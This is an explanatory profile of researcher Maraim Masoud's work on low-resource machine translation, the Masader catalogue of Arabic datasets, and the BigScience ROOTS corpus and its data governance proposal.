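# Maraim Masoud: research on Arabic language data and the BigScience project

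## Early research on machine translation in Ireland, 2019 to 2021

Maraim Masoud is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), which involves building computer systems that analyse, translate or generate human language. Masoud was based in Galway, Ireland, from 2019 to 2021, according to their papers, and was a technical lead for AI at Mastercard in November 2024, according to a speaker profile from Women in Technology. The public record consists mostly of research papers. There are at least 13 from 2019 to 2025, according to the author database CSAuthors, and most have several authors. The papers and bibliographies give no information on where Masoud studied. Reem I. Masoud, who also works on Arabic NLP, is a different researcher.

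Most NLP systems learn from a corpus, a collection of text or speech assembled for research or for training a model. Metadata are structured facts about a corpus, such as its size, dialect, licence and source. A low-resource language is a language or dialect with little usable digital data for training language systems. Many such languages have millions of speakers. A large language model (LLM) learns to predict and generate language from very large amounts of text, so gaps in the available text limit what it can do.

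Much of Masoud's later work was part of BigScience, an open research collaboration that began in May 2021 and ran for a year. More than a thousand people, divided into working groups, took part in building a multilingual LLM. They produced ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus in 59 languages, 13 of them programming languages, and used it to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Masoud as a co-author of the ROOTS paper.

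Before that, Masoud pursued four lines of work at Galway. The papers all list Masoud's affiliation as the Insight Centre for Data Analytics at the National University of Ireland Galway (now the University of Galway), but give no job title. They list the same affiliation for three of Masoud's co-authors, Mihael Arcan, Daniel Torregrosa and Sina Ahmadi, and for Paul Buitelaar, whom the university names as a professor on its NLP faculty. The 2019 translation papers came out of the NURS (Neural Machine Translation for Under-Resourced Scenarios) project. Enterprise Ireland, the state agency for Irish business, helped to fund the project, and two employees of the translation company United Language Group co-wrote one of the papers.

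### Dictionary knowledge in a neural translator

Linguists can build a translation system by writing dictionaries and grammar rules for each language, but this takes a great deal of expert time. A neural system instead learns from a parallel corpus, a set of sentences with their translations, and needs a large one. In *Leveraging Rule-Based Machine Translation Knowledge for Under-Resourced Neural Machine Translation Models*, Torregrosa, Pasricha and colleagues (2019), including Masoud, tried to combine some of the benefits of both approaches by adding linguistic knowledge from Lucy LT, an existing rule-based system, to neural models trained on only about a million sentence pairs.

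Lucy LT's dictionaries record the part of speech and the inflexion class of each word. The team added this information to the words of the source sentence as extra labels. Some words have more than one possible label, such as "snake", which can be a noun or a verb. One version of the model received every possible label joined together, and another used a separate part-of-speech tagger to discard labels that did not fit. A third version received the sentence with brackets around the phrases Lucy LT had identified. The team paired English with Spanish, Basque, Irish and Simplified Chinese. The Basque and Irish text came from film subtitles and software translations, along with Irish school textbooks in economics and geography.

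The main measure was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. In 2019 the team concluded that the grammatical labels worked as well as subword units, the now standard method of splitting words into frequent fragments so that a model can handle words it has not seen before. The results in the longer version, *Aspects of Terminological and Named Entity Knowledge within Rule-Based Machine Translation Models* (Torregrosa, Pasricha and colleagues, 2020), were less favourable. From English to Spanish, labels raised the whole-word model's score only from 34.22 to 34.46, while the plain subword model scored 35.68. On the general test sets, no label gave a statistically significant gain over the subword baseline. The bracketed sentences gave a worse score, 32.94.

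The one exception was a special test of 1,020 sentences with many forms of the Spanish verbs for "have", "can" and "say". The bracketed model scored 36.98 on it, compared with 29.70 for the baseline. Torregrosa and colleagues attributed this gain to the structural information, which may help in text with many verbs. But the model scored below the baseline on ordinary text, so it is hard to conclude much from the gain.

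The small models did well against Google Translate in the languages with less data, with BLEU scores of 50.11 against 38.97 from English to Irish and 32.95 against 19.11 from English to Basque. The comparison probably favours them, because their test sentences came from the same collections as their training text. BLEU scores were also misleading. In one Spanish example about slowing price rises in 2008, the neural baseline left out the slowdown but scored 47.48. Lucy LT's translation was stiff but kept the meaning, and it scored zero because it had no four-word sequence in common with the reference.

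### Back-translation

Parallel text is scarce for most languages, but text in a single language is much easier to find. Back-translation uses single-language text to create more sentence pairs. For example, a team might want to translate English into Irish but have few sentence pairs and plenty of Irish text. It first trains a model on those pairs to translate from Irish to English, then gives that model untranslated Irish sentences. In an invented example, the model translates *Tá an bhialann dúnta inniu* ("The restaurant is closed today") as *The restaurant is close today*. The team pairs the faulty English, as input, with the genuine Irish, as output. After doing the same with thousands of other sentences, it trains the English-to-Irish model on the original and new pairs together.

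The mistake in the English does limited harm because it is in the input, and the model still learns to write Irish from sentences that Irish speakers wrote. A team can also repeat the procedure with the improved models.

In the 2020 paper, a general English-to-Spanish subword model scored 32.87 on medical text. Torregrosa and colleagues back-translated 200,000 medical sentences, and the score rose to 42.68 after one round and 46.26 after three, about level with Google Translate. A model trained on genuine medical sentence pairs scored 58.56, so back-translation closed roughly half the gap. Further rounds did not always help, as a model using whole words instead of subwords scored lower after the second round than after the first.

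Inserting medical terms from Lucy LT's dictionary helped much less. It could fix particular errors, such as the baseline's translation of the Spanish term for "blood vessel" as "blood glass", but the overall score stayed between 31 and 32. Only 9,759 training sentences contained a medical term that the method could use. Torregrosa and colleagues also point out that back-translation supplies whole sentences, with all their other linguistic information.

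### Tamil sentences with English words in them

Masoud's first paper as lead author applied a variant of the idea to code-switching, the mixing of two languages in one utterance, as in "I put the fork en la mesa". Translation systems are usually designed for input in one language, and parallel corpora of mixed text are rare. At an Irish AI conference in December 2019, Masoud, Torregrosa and colleagues presented *Back-translation Approach for Code-switching Machine Translation*, a case study of Tamil and English. They chose these languages partly because a public dataset of 163,182 sentence pairs existed. About 14% of the tokens on its Tamil side were English.

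The team trained models on different versions of this corpus. One version kept the Tamil side as it was, and another deleted the English words from it. In the "hybrid" versions, the team replaced each embedded English word with a Tamil translation from either its own baseline model or Google Translate. This is narrower than ordinary back-translation, which produces whole new sentence pairs. The table gives the team's BLEU scores.

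| Tamil side of the corpus | Tamil to English, whole words | Tamil to English, subwords | English to Tamil, whole words | English to Tamil, subwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20.57 | 22.46 | 16.14 | 18.47 |
| English words deleted | 19.46 | 19.99 | 16.65 | 16.98 |
| English words translated by the team's model | 21.05 | 21.93 | 21.96 | 22.53 |
| English words translated by Google | 21.85 | 21.35 | 24.65 | 25.28 |

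The seemingly large gains from English to Tamil need careful interpretation because the team used the different versions of the corpus for evaluation as well as training. If the reference translations changed along with the training text, the hybrid models were scored against pure Tamil references and the baseline against mixed ones, so their scores are not quite comparable. From Tamil to English, where the references stayed in English, the hybrid models beat the baseline by at most about a point with whole words and fell slightly behind it with subwords.

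Deleting the English words usually made translations worse, which suggests that they carried meaning the models needed. The paper's text reports a loss of about 5 points from English to Tamil, but its table shows a different result against the unchanged corpus, with the subword score falling by 1.5 points and the whole-word score rising slightly. Word-by-word translation could also introduce errors. In a sentence about a photo of a stairwell, the version with Google's translations had a photo "in a man's wall".

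Code-switching remains an open problem for Arabic too. *Data Augmentation Techniques for Machine Translation of Code-Switched Texts* (Hamed, Habash and Vu, 2023) compares back-translation, word replacement and methods from linguistic theory for Egyptian Arabic mixed with English.

### Sorani Kurdish

For *Towards Machine Translation for the Kurdish Language* (2020), Ahmadi and Masoud had much less data than the Tamil study, which started from a corpus of reasonable size. Kurdish has 20 to 30 million speakers. The paper, which misprints Masoud's first name as "Mariam", deals with Sorani, a major Kurdish dialect of Iraq and Iran. Its speakers mostly write it in an Arabic-based script without an agreed spelling.

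Ahmadi and Masoud gathered all the public parallel text they could find. Tanzil, a collection of Quran translations, supplied 92,354 sentence pairs. TED talk subtitles added 2,358, and KurdNet, a Kurdish version of the dictionary database WordNet, added 4,663 short definitions. More than nine tenths of the material was therefore from the Quran, in one Sorani translation paired with 11 English ones.

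It also needed a lot of cleaning. The Kurdish translator had put interpretation in parentheses among the verses, and some names kept their Arabic spelling. Letters that look alike had different encodings. The word for "and", a single letter, was often attached to the word before it. The pair counted how often each word occurred with and without the extra letter in a separate Kurdish corpus, and split off the letter where the shorter form was more common. The word for "guilty", for example, appeared 1,218 times on its own and 5 times with "and" attached.

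No tool existed for dividing Kurdish text into tokens, the units a model works with, so Ahmadi and Masoud trained three tokenizers that learn their units from raw text. They compared these with a simple rule that splits text at spaces and punctuation. The rule gave the best results on the mixed test set, with BLEU scores of 19.95 from Kurdish to English and 52.94 from English to Kurdish.

The best English-to-Kurdish score was 59.28 on Quran verses from Tanzil, 3.90 on KurdNet definitions and practically zero on TED subtitles. The 59.28 mostly reflects the Quran text rather than very good translation, which a score above 50 would normally indicate. Ahmadi and Masoud attribute the advantage of this direction to the 11 English versions of each Kurdish verse, and concede that the imbalance made the models overfit, that is, fit the training text too closely. They also describe no step to keep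 all the versions of a verse on the same side of the split between training and test data. This may be a further problem, because the same Kurdish verse could then appear in both, and a model could raise its test score by reproducing it.

The paper was a first attempt, and it had no baseline system for comparison. Its more lasting contribution is probably its account of the data's flaws, along with the datasets, tokenizers and outputs that the pair released on GitHub. Later that year, Ahmadi and other colleagues built a better parallel corpus from multilingual news sites.

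### Knowledge graphs, and the data problems that returned

The last paper of the Galway period was about knowledge graphs rather than translation. A knowledge graph stores facts as a network of things or concepts linked by the relations between them. Companies hold the raw material for such graphs in both documents and databases. In *Automatic Construction of Knowledge Graphs from Text and Structured Data*, Masoud, Pereira and colleagues (2021) reviewed methods that combine the two. They started from six surveys they already knew, followed up the references to reach 131 papers, and kept 35.

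They sorted these papers by when they combine text and structured data. Three papers in their table enrich the documents before building the graph, 14 combine the sources during construction, and 17 build a graph from text first and link or merge it with other data afterwards. Almost all assume that the structured data already form a graph, so a company with records in ordinary tables would find much less to use. The review is labelled preliminary, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. It gives 33 of 40 as the share of papers that aim only to extend a graph, although it had kept 35 papers, and its table also lists ten of the 33 under checking a graph for errors.

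Masoud again met several difficulties from the translation papers when working on Arabic, including dialects and the need to find out what a dataset contains. The 2019 paper with Torregrosa had cited research on translating Levantine and Maghrebi Arabic, where part-of-speech information helped make up for scarce data. The Kurdish study found only by inspection that one source was full of commentary and that another aligned whole paragraphs as if they were sentences. According to the abstract of Masader, the Arabic dataset catalogue that Masoud co-wrote, most published datasets lack metadata describing their attributes, and the problem is worse for low-resource dialects. None of these papers explains why Masoud moved to Arabic.

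## Cataloguing Arabic datasets and sourcing text for BigScience, 2021 to 2023

Masoud, by then listed as an independent researcher, was the second of four authors on the October 2021 paper about Masader, the online catalogue of Arabic datasets. The work came out of BigScience's data sourcing group. Data sourcing means finding, selecting and documenting the text that goes into a corpus. The other three, Zaid Alyafeai, Mustafa Ghaleb and Maged Al-shaibani, were at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia.

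Alyafeai, then a doctoral student, had co-founded ARBML, a group of researchers who develop open-source tools for Arabic. The group's projects on GitHub include a speech recognition system, a tokenization library and Masader. According to Alyafeai's website, they also worked on tokenization and prompting for BigScience.

A 2017 survey by Wajdi Zaghouani covered about 80 free Arabic corpora, but some of its links had stopped working by 2021. Another survey, from 2021, linked to about 52 Arabic datasets. Alyafeai, Masoud and colleagues created *Masader* (2022) to give researchers a catalogue they could search and update, with enough metadata to judge whether a dataset suited their work.

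### How the team built Masader

In July and August 2021 the team searched Google, GitHub, Hugging Face and several other repositories and publication indexes for Arabic datasets, and found about 299 resources. They kept only text or speech datasets that dated from after 2010, came with a publication and were suitable for an NLP task. The date cutoff limited the catalogue to roughly the period of deep learning.

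The team removed 93 resources under these criteria, leaving 206. They finished adding metadata to each one in September, then checked the results and removed two duplicates and four datasets with the wrong year, leaving 200. The preprint of *Masader* (Alyafeai, Masoud and colleagues, 2021) instead gives 207 datasets after filtering, with seven removed later. The conference version's numbers fit the 93 rejections better.

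Each dataset has 25 attributes in five groups.

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Publication | Paper title, paper link, year, venue title, venue name, venue type |
| Content | Volume, unit, tokenized or not, script, form (text or speech), collection style, domain, ethical risks |
| Accessibility | Provider, host, link, licence, cost |
| Diversity | Language, dialect, subsets |
| Evaluation | Tasks, test split, related datasets |

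The dialect attribute needed the most adaptation to Arabic. Education and the media use Modern Standard Arabic, while everyday speech varies from country to country. Masader has 29 dialect categories: one for Modern Standard Arabic, one for classical and Quranic text, four for regions, 22 for individual countries, and one for everything else, including code-switched text, which was the subject of Masoud's Tamil study.

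The team retrieved most of the publication details automatically from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. The four authors, all fluent Arabic speakers, entered the rest by hand in a shared spreadsheet. For each dataset, they opened the link, examined the paper and filled in a row, noting missing attributes and conflicts between the paper and the download. If the stated size was wrong, they recorded the size of the downloaded data.

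The annotators resolved doubtful entries by discussion. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed, so it is hard to know how consistent they were in judging things such as ethical risk. It also doesn't record which entries Masoud wrote.

### An example: the Shami corpus

Shami is a corpus of social media text in Levantine Arabic, which Abu Kwaik and colleagues published in 2018. Its card in Masader lists 117,805 sentences in four subsets: 48,159 Syrian, 32,078 Jordanian, 21,264 Palestinian and 16,304 Lebanese. The subsets share the rest of the main entry's metadata.

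The card lists Shami as free to download from GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows reuse and modification. The listed task is dialect identification, or working out which dialect a text is in. Shami has no separate test set, and its ethical risk is listed as "medium", the label for datasets that may contain personal information. Syrian sentences outnumber Lebanese ones by almost three to one, so a model trained on the whole corpus would be trained on much more Syrian than Lebanese.

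The catalogue has some inconsistencies. In the version of this entry on ARBML's *Masader* page, the Palestinian subset's dialect label is a country code, but the other three subsets have only a country name. A program searching by country code would find only one of the four subsets.

### What the catalogue showed about Arabic data

More than 80% of the datasets from the most recent three years were free to access, which Alyafeai and colleagues considered very promising. But this figure covers only the datasets they accepted. More than half of the 93 resources they rejected had no online presence or no clear means of access, and they also excluded datasets available only by writing to the authors. The share of all published Arabic datasets that are easy to obtain is therefore probably much lower.

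About half of the 200 datasets had no licence, so even when the data is free to access, a researcher can't be sure whether they may train a model on the text or share a cleaned copy. GitHub hosted about half of the catalogue, and nearly a quarter was on miscellaneous websites. Some researchers had put datasets on their university web pages, and the links broke when they left the university.

Dialect coverage was uneven. Only 23 datasets had subsets for different dialects. Egyptian appeared most often, followed by Algerian, Moroccan and Saudi. Somali, Djiboutian and Mauritanian Arabic had three datasets each, and the Comoros had none. These counts don't measure how much text each dialect has.

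Much of the dialect data came from social media, where people tend to write as they speak. Social media was the source of 61 of the 200 datasets, and its posts can contain personal information. The team rated about 30% of the catalogue as medium or high risk, using "high" for datasets that might also contain toxic or hateful text. They found no explicit warnings about such risks from the datasets' creators. Some creators had also collected text from websites without considering the sites' rules or the laws of the countries concerned.

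More than 60% of the datasets in Masader had no fixed test set, so researchers have to choose their own random split and can't compare their scores with anyone else's. Some datasets were machine translations of material in other languages, with no information about the translation system, its errors or any checks by native speakers. The Masader paper calls this approach risky for benchmarks in areas such as common-sense reasoning. Masoud knew the weaknesses of machine translation well from the Galway papers, but the Masader paper doesn't attribute this point to them individually.

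To address these problems, the paper recommends that researchers keep datasets in public repositories, state the licence, describe how they collected and annotated the data, and explain the ethical risks and how to reduce them. For documentation, it suggests two existing frameworks, datasheets and data statements, which set out what a dataset's creators should disclose.

The team acknowledged that their survey favoured datasets that already had good metadata or used the expected keywords, and that it left out the repositories META-SHARE and CLARIN because of fees or restricted registration. The catalogue was therefore a large sample of Arabic data, probably better documented than average.

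Machine translation and sentiment analysis were the most common tasks in the 2021 survey. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found a similar concentration in 366 Arabic datasets for post-training, the stage in which developers teach an existing language model to follow instructions and perform tasks. Translation made up 42.3% of them and question answering 38.3%. None were for code generation or function calling, in which a model operates other software. The two surveys cover different kinds of dataset, so they can't show a trend, but the later one suggests that a growing number of Arabic datasets did not by itself fill the gaps.

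### Growth and automation

Masader's first website was a simple front end to the team's spreadsheet, so changes to the spreadsheet appeared on the site immediately. In August 2022 a larger group, again including Masoud, published *Masader Plus*, which describes a new interface with better browsing and filtering, and an API that lets other programs retrieve the metadata. By then the catalogue had more than 500 datasets.

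ARBML now gives the total as more than 600 datasets, with entries from more than 40 contributors. Growth has slowed, from about 300 datasets added in the catalogue's first ten months to only about 100 in the years since. Anyone can propose a dataset through an online form, but someone still has to read the paper and fill in the attributes.

Alyafeai, Al-Shaibani and Ghanem (2025) later tried to automate this work in *MOLE*, which builds directly on Masader's attributes, though Masoud is not an author. They give an LLM the text of a paper with a question for each attribute, such as "What is the license of the dataset?", and often a list of permitted answers. Software then checks the format of the output and corrects some errors. There are now 32 attributes for Arabic. A new attribute, "Derived From", replaces "Related datasets" and records which earlier datasets a new dataset reuses. This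 helps researchers notice when test material may also be in a model's training data.

The team tested seven LLMs on 46 papers that they had annotated by hand, 21 of them about Arabic datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, with 67.42 out of 100, and scored 65.31 on the Arabic papers. The models did worst on accessibility, where none scored above 59, partly because papers often leave out the licence, which may only appear on the page that hosts the data. All the models did better when they could read that page. So automation can save a lot of reading, but it is limited by the same poor documentation that the Masader team found in 2021.

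Large models are also expensive to run on thousands of papers. In the follow-up paper *MeXtract*, Alyafeai, Al-Shaibani and Ghanem (2025) trained small models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 1,889 papers that a larger LLM had annotated. The largest scored 70.81 on Arabic papers, up from 49.99 before this training. Arabic was still its weakest category among the dataset papers. These scores are not comparable with those from MOLE because the new scoring gives partial credit for nearly correct answers.

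### The BigScience Catalogue

Masader covered only Arabic and included only datasets with a publication. BigScience needed text in dozens of languages, some of which had very few published datasets. Its data sourcing group therefore built a second catalogue, the BigScience Catalogue, which Angelina McMillan-Major and colleagues described in a 2022 paper. Anyone could submit a source and its metadata through an online tool.

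The group held hackathons to find contributors who knew the languages, working with local machine learning communities including Machine Learning Tokyo, LatinX in AI and Masakhane, which works on African languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that the effort produced 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. The group collected the metadata first and used it to choose which sources to include.

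This approach gave people who knew a language a say in what went into the corpus. But a catalogue entry only describes a source, and getting usable text from that source can take a lot of work. A source might be a finished dataset, a collection of documents or a website, and each had its own format and owner.

### From catalogue entries to ROOTS

Volunteers first gathered the sources from both catalogues in one place on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models. They then separated the text by language and converted it to a common format, keeping enough metadata to trace each document to its origin. Where sources overlapped, the volunteers chose which to keep. For example, the sources included both a raw and a processed version of OpenITI, a historical Arabic corpus, and they kept the processed one.

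The team took web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. They started with 192 addresses from the BigScience Catalogue and 456 more suggested by participants, leaving 614 after removing duplicates. They obtained text from 539 of these sites and later dropped many small or low-quality ones. Only one Arabic site remained in the final corpus, compared with 108 in Spanish, partly because the extra suggestions were meant to broaden the English, Spanish and Chinese data.

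Arabic therefore depended much more on existing datasets, which is where Masader was useful. The ROOTS paper lists ten Arabic-only datasets, including book reviews, a corpus of classical Arabic and one of 1.5 billion words. Arabic also appears in multilingual collections such as film subtitles and United Nations documents. The paper doesn't identify which of these the team found through Masader, so the catalogue's exact contribution can't be measured.

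Sources that the community selected and documented make up 62% of ROOTS. The other 38% comes from OSCAR, an existing collection of web text. Laurençon and colleagues give two reasons for adding OSCAR. Earlier LLMs had relied heavily on web crawls, so BLOOM would have been hard to compare with them if it had not used any. The selected sources also fell about a third short of the amount of text the team wanted for its computing budget.

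Arabic accounts for about 75 gigabytes of ROOTS, or 4.6%, making it the sixth-largest natural language in the corpus after English (30.03%), Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The team measured how many tokens BLOOM's tokenizer needed for each part of the corpus, since text that differs from the rest tends to break into more pieces. AraBench, a dataset of spoken Arabic, was one of the outliers. This suggests that most of the Arabic in ROOTS is in more formal varieties, as expected from the gaps Masader had recorded.

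African languages other than Arabic, which the paper counts under Eurasia, have far less text. ROOTS includes 22 of them, nearly half of its 46 natural languages, but together they have only about 0.4 gigabytes, or roughly 0.03% of the corpus. More than half of that is Swahili. Tumbuka, a language of southern Africa, has about 170 kilobytes, the length of a very short book.

Using OSCAR widened this gap, because the team only took its text in the 13 languages for which native speakers had helped set the filters. These included Arabic but none of the 22 African languages. The hackathons had found African sources, but these contained little text, and there was no web crawl to add to them. Counting languages or catalogue entries would therefore give a much more favourable picture of the corpus than counting bytes.

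### Masoud's part in the work

The ROOTS paper has more than 50 authors and ends with a list of what each of them did. It credits Masoud with sourcing some of the Arabic datasets, contributing to the list of Arabic closed-class words, and helping to write the paper. It credits Alyafeai with helping to find a list of Arabic datasets to include.

The team used closed-class words, the small, fairly fixed set of prepositions, pronouns, conjunctions and similar words that hold sentences together, to detect web pages written for search engines instead of people. Ordinary writing is full of these words, so a page with very few of them is probably not ordinary writing. For example, a page written for search engines might read "cheap hotels Cairo hotel booking Cairo best hotels", which has plenty of nouns but no word such as "in", "the" or "of".

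For each language, the team started with existing lists of closed-class words, and native speakers reviewed them. The software discarded any document in which too small a share of the words were on the list. Laurençon and colleagues describe a low share as one of the best indicators that no human wrote the text.

Words missing from the list would make genuine Arabic look like spam. Arabic poses a further difficulty, similar to the one Masoud met in Kurdish, because the word for "and" is attached to the next word and a simple count of separate words can miss it. This is one reason to set a separate cutoff for each language, as the team did with help from native speakers. Together, the filters removed 20.3% of the Arabic documents in OSCAR, compared with 17.2% of the English and 48.8% of the Bengali documents.

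## The data governance proposal written with Yacine Jernite, 2022

A BigScience working group considered who should control the ROOTS text after it had been chosen and cleaned. This is a question of data governance, meaning the rules and institutions that determine who may hold, use, share or remove data. The group's proposal, *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022), appeared at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Masoud is its fifth author, listed as an independent researcher in Dublin.

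The first author, Yacine Jernite, works at Hugging Face, whose platform hosts ROOTS. Jernite has a doctorate from New York University, leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, and coordinated data research within BigScience, according to the biography in the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Yacine Jernite*. Laurençon and colleagues credit Jernite with defining the main goals of the ROOTS project, advising on collection and filtering, and contributing sourcing tools and early cleaning scripts.

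### The problem

Text in a training corpus comes from people and is often about people. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the finished model, calls these people "data subjects" and calls the people and institutions that may legally own the text "rights-holders". The two groups are often different. For example, a newspaper can own an interview, while the person interviewed has a privacy interest in it.

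The rights also vary by country. Under the EU's data protection law, people can in some cases require an organisation to delete their personal data. Fair use generally protects academic researchers who copy text, but as Laurençon and colleagues point out, some jurisdictions do not recognise it, and it may not cover research in companies. A corpus with text from dozens of countries is subject to many such laws at once.

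*Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pai and colleagues, 2022), an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes two extreme ways of handling training data. A project can keep all its data private, or it can use only data that anyone may share without harm. Private data is hard for outsiders to check. Using only shareable data excludes communities that want to take part in research without giving up control of their text. The proposal was meant to fall between the two, giving researchers access to data for particular purposes while someone else kept control of it.

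The governance paper separates governance from sourcing and tooling. Governance covers what text a project may use, who decides, and whether others can obtain copies. Sourcing is the kind of work Masoud did for Masader, and tooling is the software that cleans, indexes and displays the text. With a newspaper archive, for example, sourcing would identify the archive and tooling would extract the articles from its web pages, but neither would establish whether the publisher had agreed to their use. Ideally, a project would answer the governance questions first.

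### The guiding values

Participants arrived at the values through discussion. An early BigScience project page records a consensus on five: licensing and attribution, privacy, inclusion, autonomy, and benevolence, which made the other rights subject to doing no harm. The governance paper has eight, and an article by Jernite and colleagues covers mostly the same values under five broader headings.

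| Heading | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Inclusion, representation and non-discrimination | Equal access to cultural resources and language technology, without prejudice |
| Autonomy, consent and contestation | Individuals and communities can control whether public resources include their language data |
| Privacy | Individuals can control who has access to their personal information |
| Just rewards, licensing and attribution | People share in the financial and social benefits of their language and data, partly through legal control of their work |
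| Local knowledge and participation | Local views take precedence in local decisions, and the definitions can change with feedback |

BigScience also had an ethical charter for the whole project, with values such as openness, reproducibility and responsibility. The data groups wrote a separate list of values because text has uses and consequences outside machine learning, where the people it concerns also have rights.

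These values can conflict. Speakers of an Arabic dialect might want language models to handle it well, which requires text in that dialect. Much of the available text is on social media, and the people who posted it may not want a model to learn from it. BigScience adopted value pluralism, which has no fixed ranking of values, so people close to the data would have to decide each case. This makes sense for an international project, but two institutions could reach opposite decisions about similar data, and no one could tell from the list of values which was right.

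### Six actors and the agreements between them

The proposal has six kinds of actor. If researchers wanted to use the archive of a Moroccan newspaper, for example, the newspaper and its freelance writers would be the rights-holders. A national library with a digital copy would be the data provider, and a university in the region that stored the copy and controlled access to it would be the data host. A research group that used the text to train or study a model would be a data modeler. Data helpers, such as legal experts and advocates, advise the others, and the Data Stewardship Organization coordinates the network.

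One institution can have more than one role. BigScience's early page lists national libraries as possible providers and hosts. BigScience asked hosts to serve their data for at least a year. Jernite and colleagues wanted each host to be culturally and legally close to its providers. For example, if a Moroccan newspaper provided data, a Moroccan university would probably be better placed than an American company to judge whether a project fit the newspaper's intentions, and it would be subject to the same national law.

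Contracts connect these actors. Under the "flow-down" rule, each recipient of the data has to pass on the restrictions that came with it. If the library forbids redistribution, the university must put the same condition in its contract with the research group. Without this rule, a restriction would bind only the first recipient.

BigScience's *Data Provider-Host Agreement*, a draft numbered 0.1, shows how the first of these contracts could work. The provider can let the host publish the data under an open licence, or limit access to users who sign a promise not to pass the data on or who log in to a controlled system. The provider can also require the host to remove personal information before sharing the data, and can restrict its use, for instance to projects that release their models openly.

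The draft agreement describes the host's licence as "irrevocable" and "perpetual", yet either side can end the agreement by giving reasons and 60 days' notice. It also lists a governing-law clause among the parts that outlast the agreement, but contains no such clause. This is a serious omission in a contract meant for use across borders, since the parties wouldn't know which country's law applied.

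The draft also allows no fees or royalties, and each side pays its own costs. That is understandable for volunteer research, but it does little for the financial side of "just rewards". The provider must also guarantee that it owns the data or has the necessary rights. Many providers of Arabic data would find this difficult, given that about half of the datasets in Masader had no licence.

### How a removal request would work

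Suppose a writer wants one of their old columns removed from the newspaper archive. They send a request to the university, which hosts the archive. The university checks that the request is legitimate, with advice from a data helper if the law is unclear, and deletes the column from its copy. It then uses its record of agreements to find which modelers received the archive, and tells them to delete the column too. The modelers must also remove it from any cleaned or combined versions they have made, and pass the request on to anyone they were allowed to share the text with. If a modeler later gets a fresh copy from the university for another project, that copy won't include the column.

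The procedure works only if the host knows who has the data. Once copies circulate freely, people can download one from a stranger without signing anything, and the host cannot contact them. Even if every registered modeler deletes the column, it remains in the unregistered copies, and people can keep copying those. The proposal therefore depends on controlled access, and making a corpus freely available is very hard to reverse.

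Trained models are a further difficulty because deleting text from the corpus doesn't reverse the changes it made to a model's parameters during training. Under the draft agreement, both sides must stop using the data within 14 days of the agreement ending and then delete it, but existing "derived work" is unaffected. The draft defines derived work as any artifact created using the data, which would include a trained model.

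A model can also repeat parts of its training text. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *The ROOTS Search Tool*, found that BLOOM could correctly complete Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which had at least 47 sources in ROOTS, but not a less famous passage from *Macbeth*, which had at least seven. A single newspaper column is therefore less likely than a famous speech to reappear word for word, but removing it from ROOTS today would not change the copies of BLOOM that people have already downloaded. To be sure that BLOOM contained nothing from the column, its developers would have to retrain it without that text, which is very expensive for a model of its size.

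### What BigScience put into practice

BigScience carried out only part of the plan. According to *BLOOM*, there was not enough time before training to fully establish the international organisation. The team asked some providers for explicit permission, including the French newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a large corpus of scientific papers. It also kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing, so that it could trace each one and treat it according to its conditions.

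The release of ROOTS also followed the proposal fairly closely. Each source had its own terms, and after considering licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians, the team judged that it could distribute 223 of the 498 component datasets, or about 45%. Researchers who needed the full corpus could apply for access by describing their project.

The conditions on the released datasets are much weaker. To open files in the gated Arabic datasets on Hugging Face, a user has to log in, share their contact information and agree to abide by the BigScience ethical charter. BigScience wrote the charter as a statement of values, and it has no clause about passing data on or deleting it after a removal request. A dataset's own licence may add restrictions. The charter alone can't provide flow-down, although the contact information would help a host reach registered users.

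Hosting was also more centralised than in the proposal. BigScience had approached possible partners in the United States, Japan, Kenya, France and Vietnam, but it released ROOTS through Hugging Face's platform, so one company filled much of the role that the proposal gives to a network of regional hosts.

The project departed furthest from the proposal in its use of crawled text. OSCAR, the web collection in ROOTS, contains text from enormous numbers of people who never dealt with BigScience. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that using this text is in tension with the values of consent and privacy, and consider it "next to impossible" to identify the contributors and ask for their consent. They raise similar concerns about some of the existing datasets, including a Chinese web corpus. Agreements with providers can't solve this, because the organisation that supplies a web crawl usually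 has no relationship with the people who wrote the pages.

The team tried to reduce the privacy risk by replacing email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers in OSCAR before training. Laurençon and colleagues describe this removal as far from exhaustive. Piktus and colleagues add that the stored dataset still contained the unredacted text, so anyone with access to it could see the identifiers.

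Piktus and colleagues' search tool filled one gap in the proposal, since people can't ask for the removal of text they don't know is there. It covers the whole corpus but returns extracts of at most 128 words, with identifiable personal information hidden, so users can inspect ROOTS without being able to rebuild it. They can also flag results that may infringe someone's privacy or intellectual property, but Piktus and colleagues intended the flags mainly as material for future research. BigScience's governance structure had operated only for the duration of the workshop, so by early 2023 the organisation that was supposed to act on such reports was no longer operating. Piktus and colleagues left removals to any later project that might use the same hosts and agreements.

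### Criticism from inside and outside the project

Much of the detailed criticism comes from BigScience's own members. In the case study *BigScience* (2022), Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, including Jernite, acknowledge that work on governance should precede the search for sources. The project had wanted to avoid the usual approach of "train first, ask questions later". But its limited time on a French public supercomputer set a deadline for the corpus, so the groups had to do much of this work in parallel, choosing sources before the rules for choosing them were finished.

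BigScience also had no legal entity and no money for expenses such as licensing fees. Akiki and colleagues reply that a formal organisation would have taken too long to set up, and that many participants from companies would have needed their managers' approval to join it. But the informal group relied on volunteers, and Hugging Face often had to supply staff or other resources to meet a deadline. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help.

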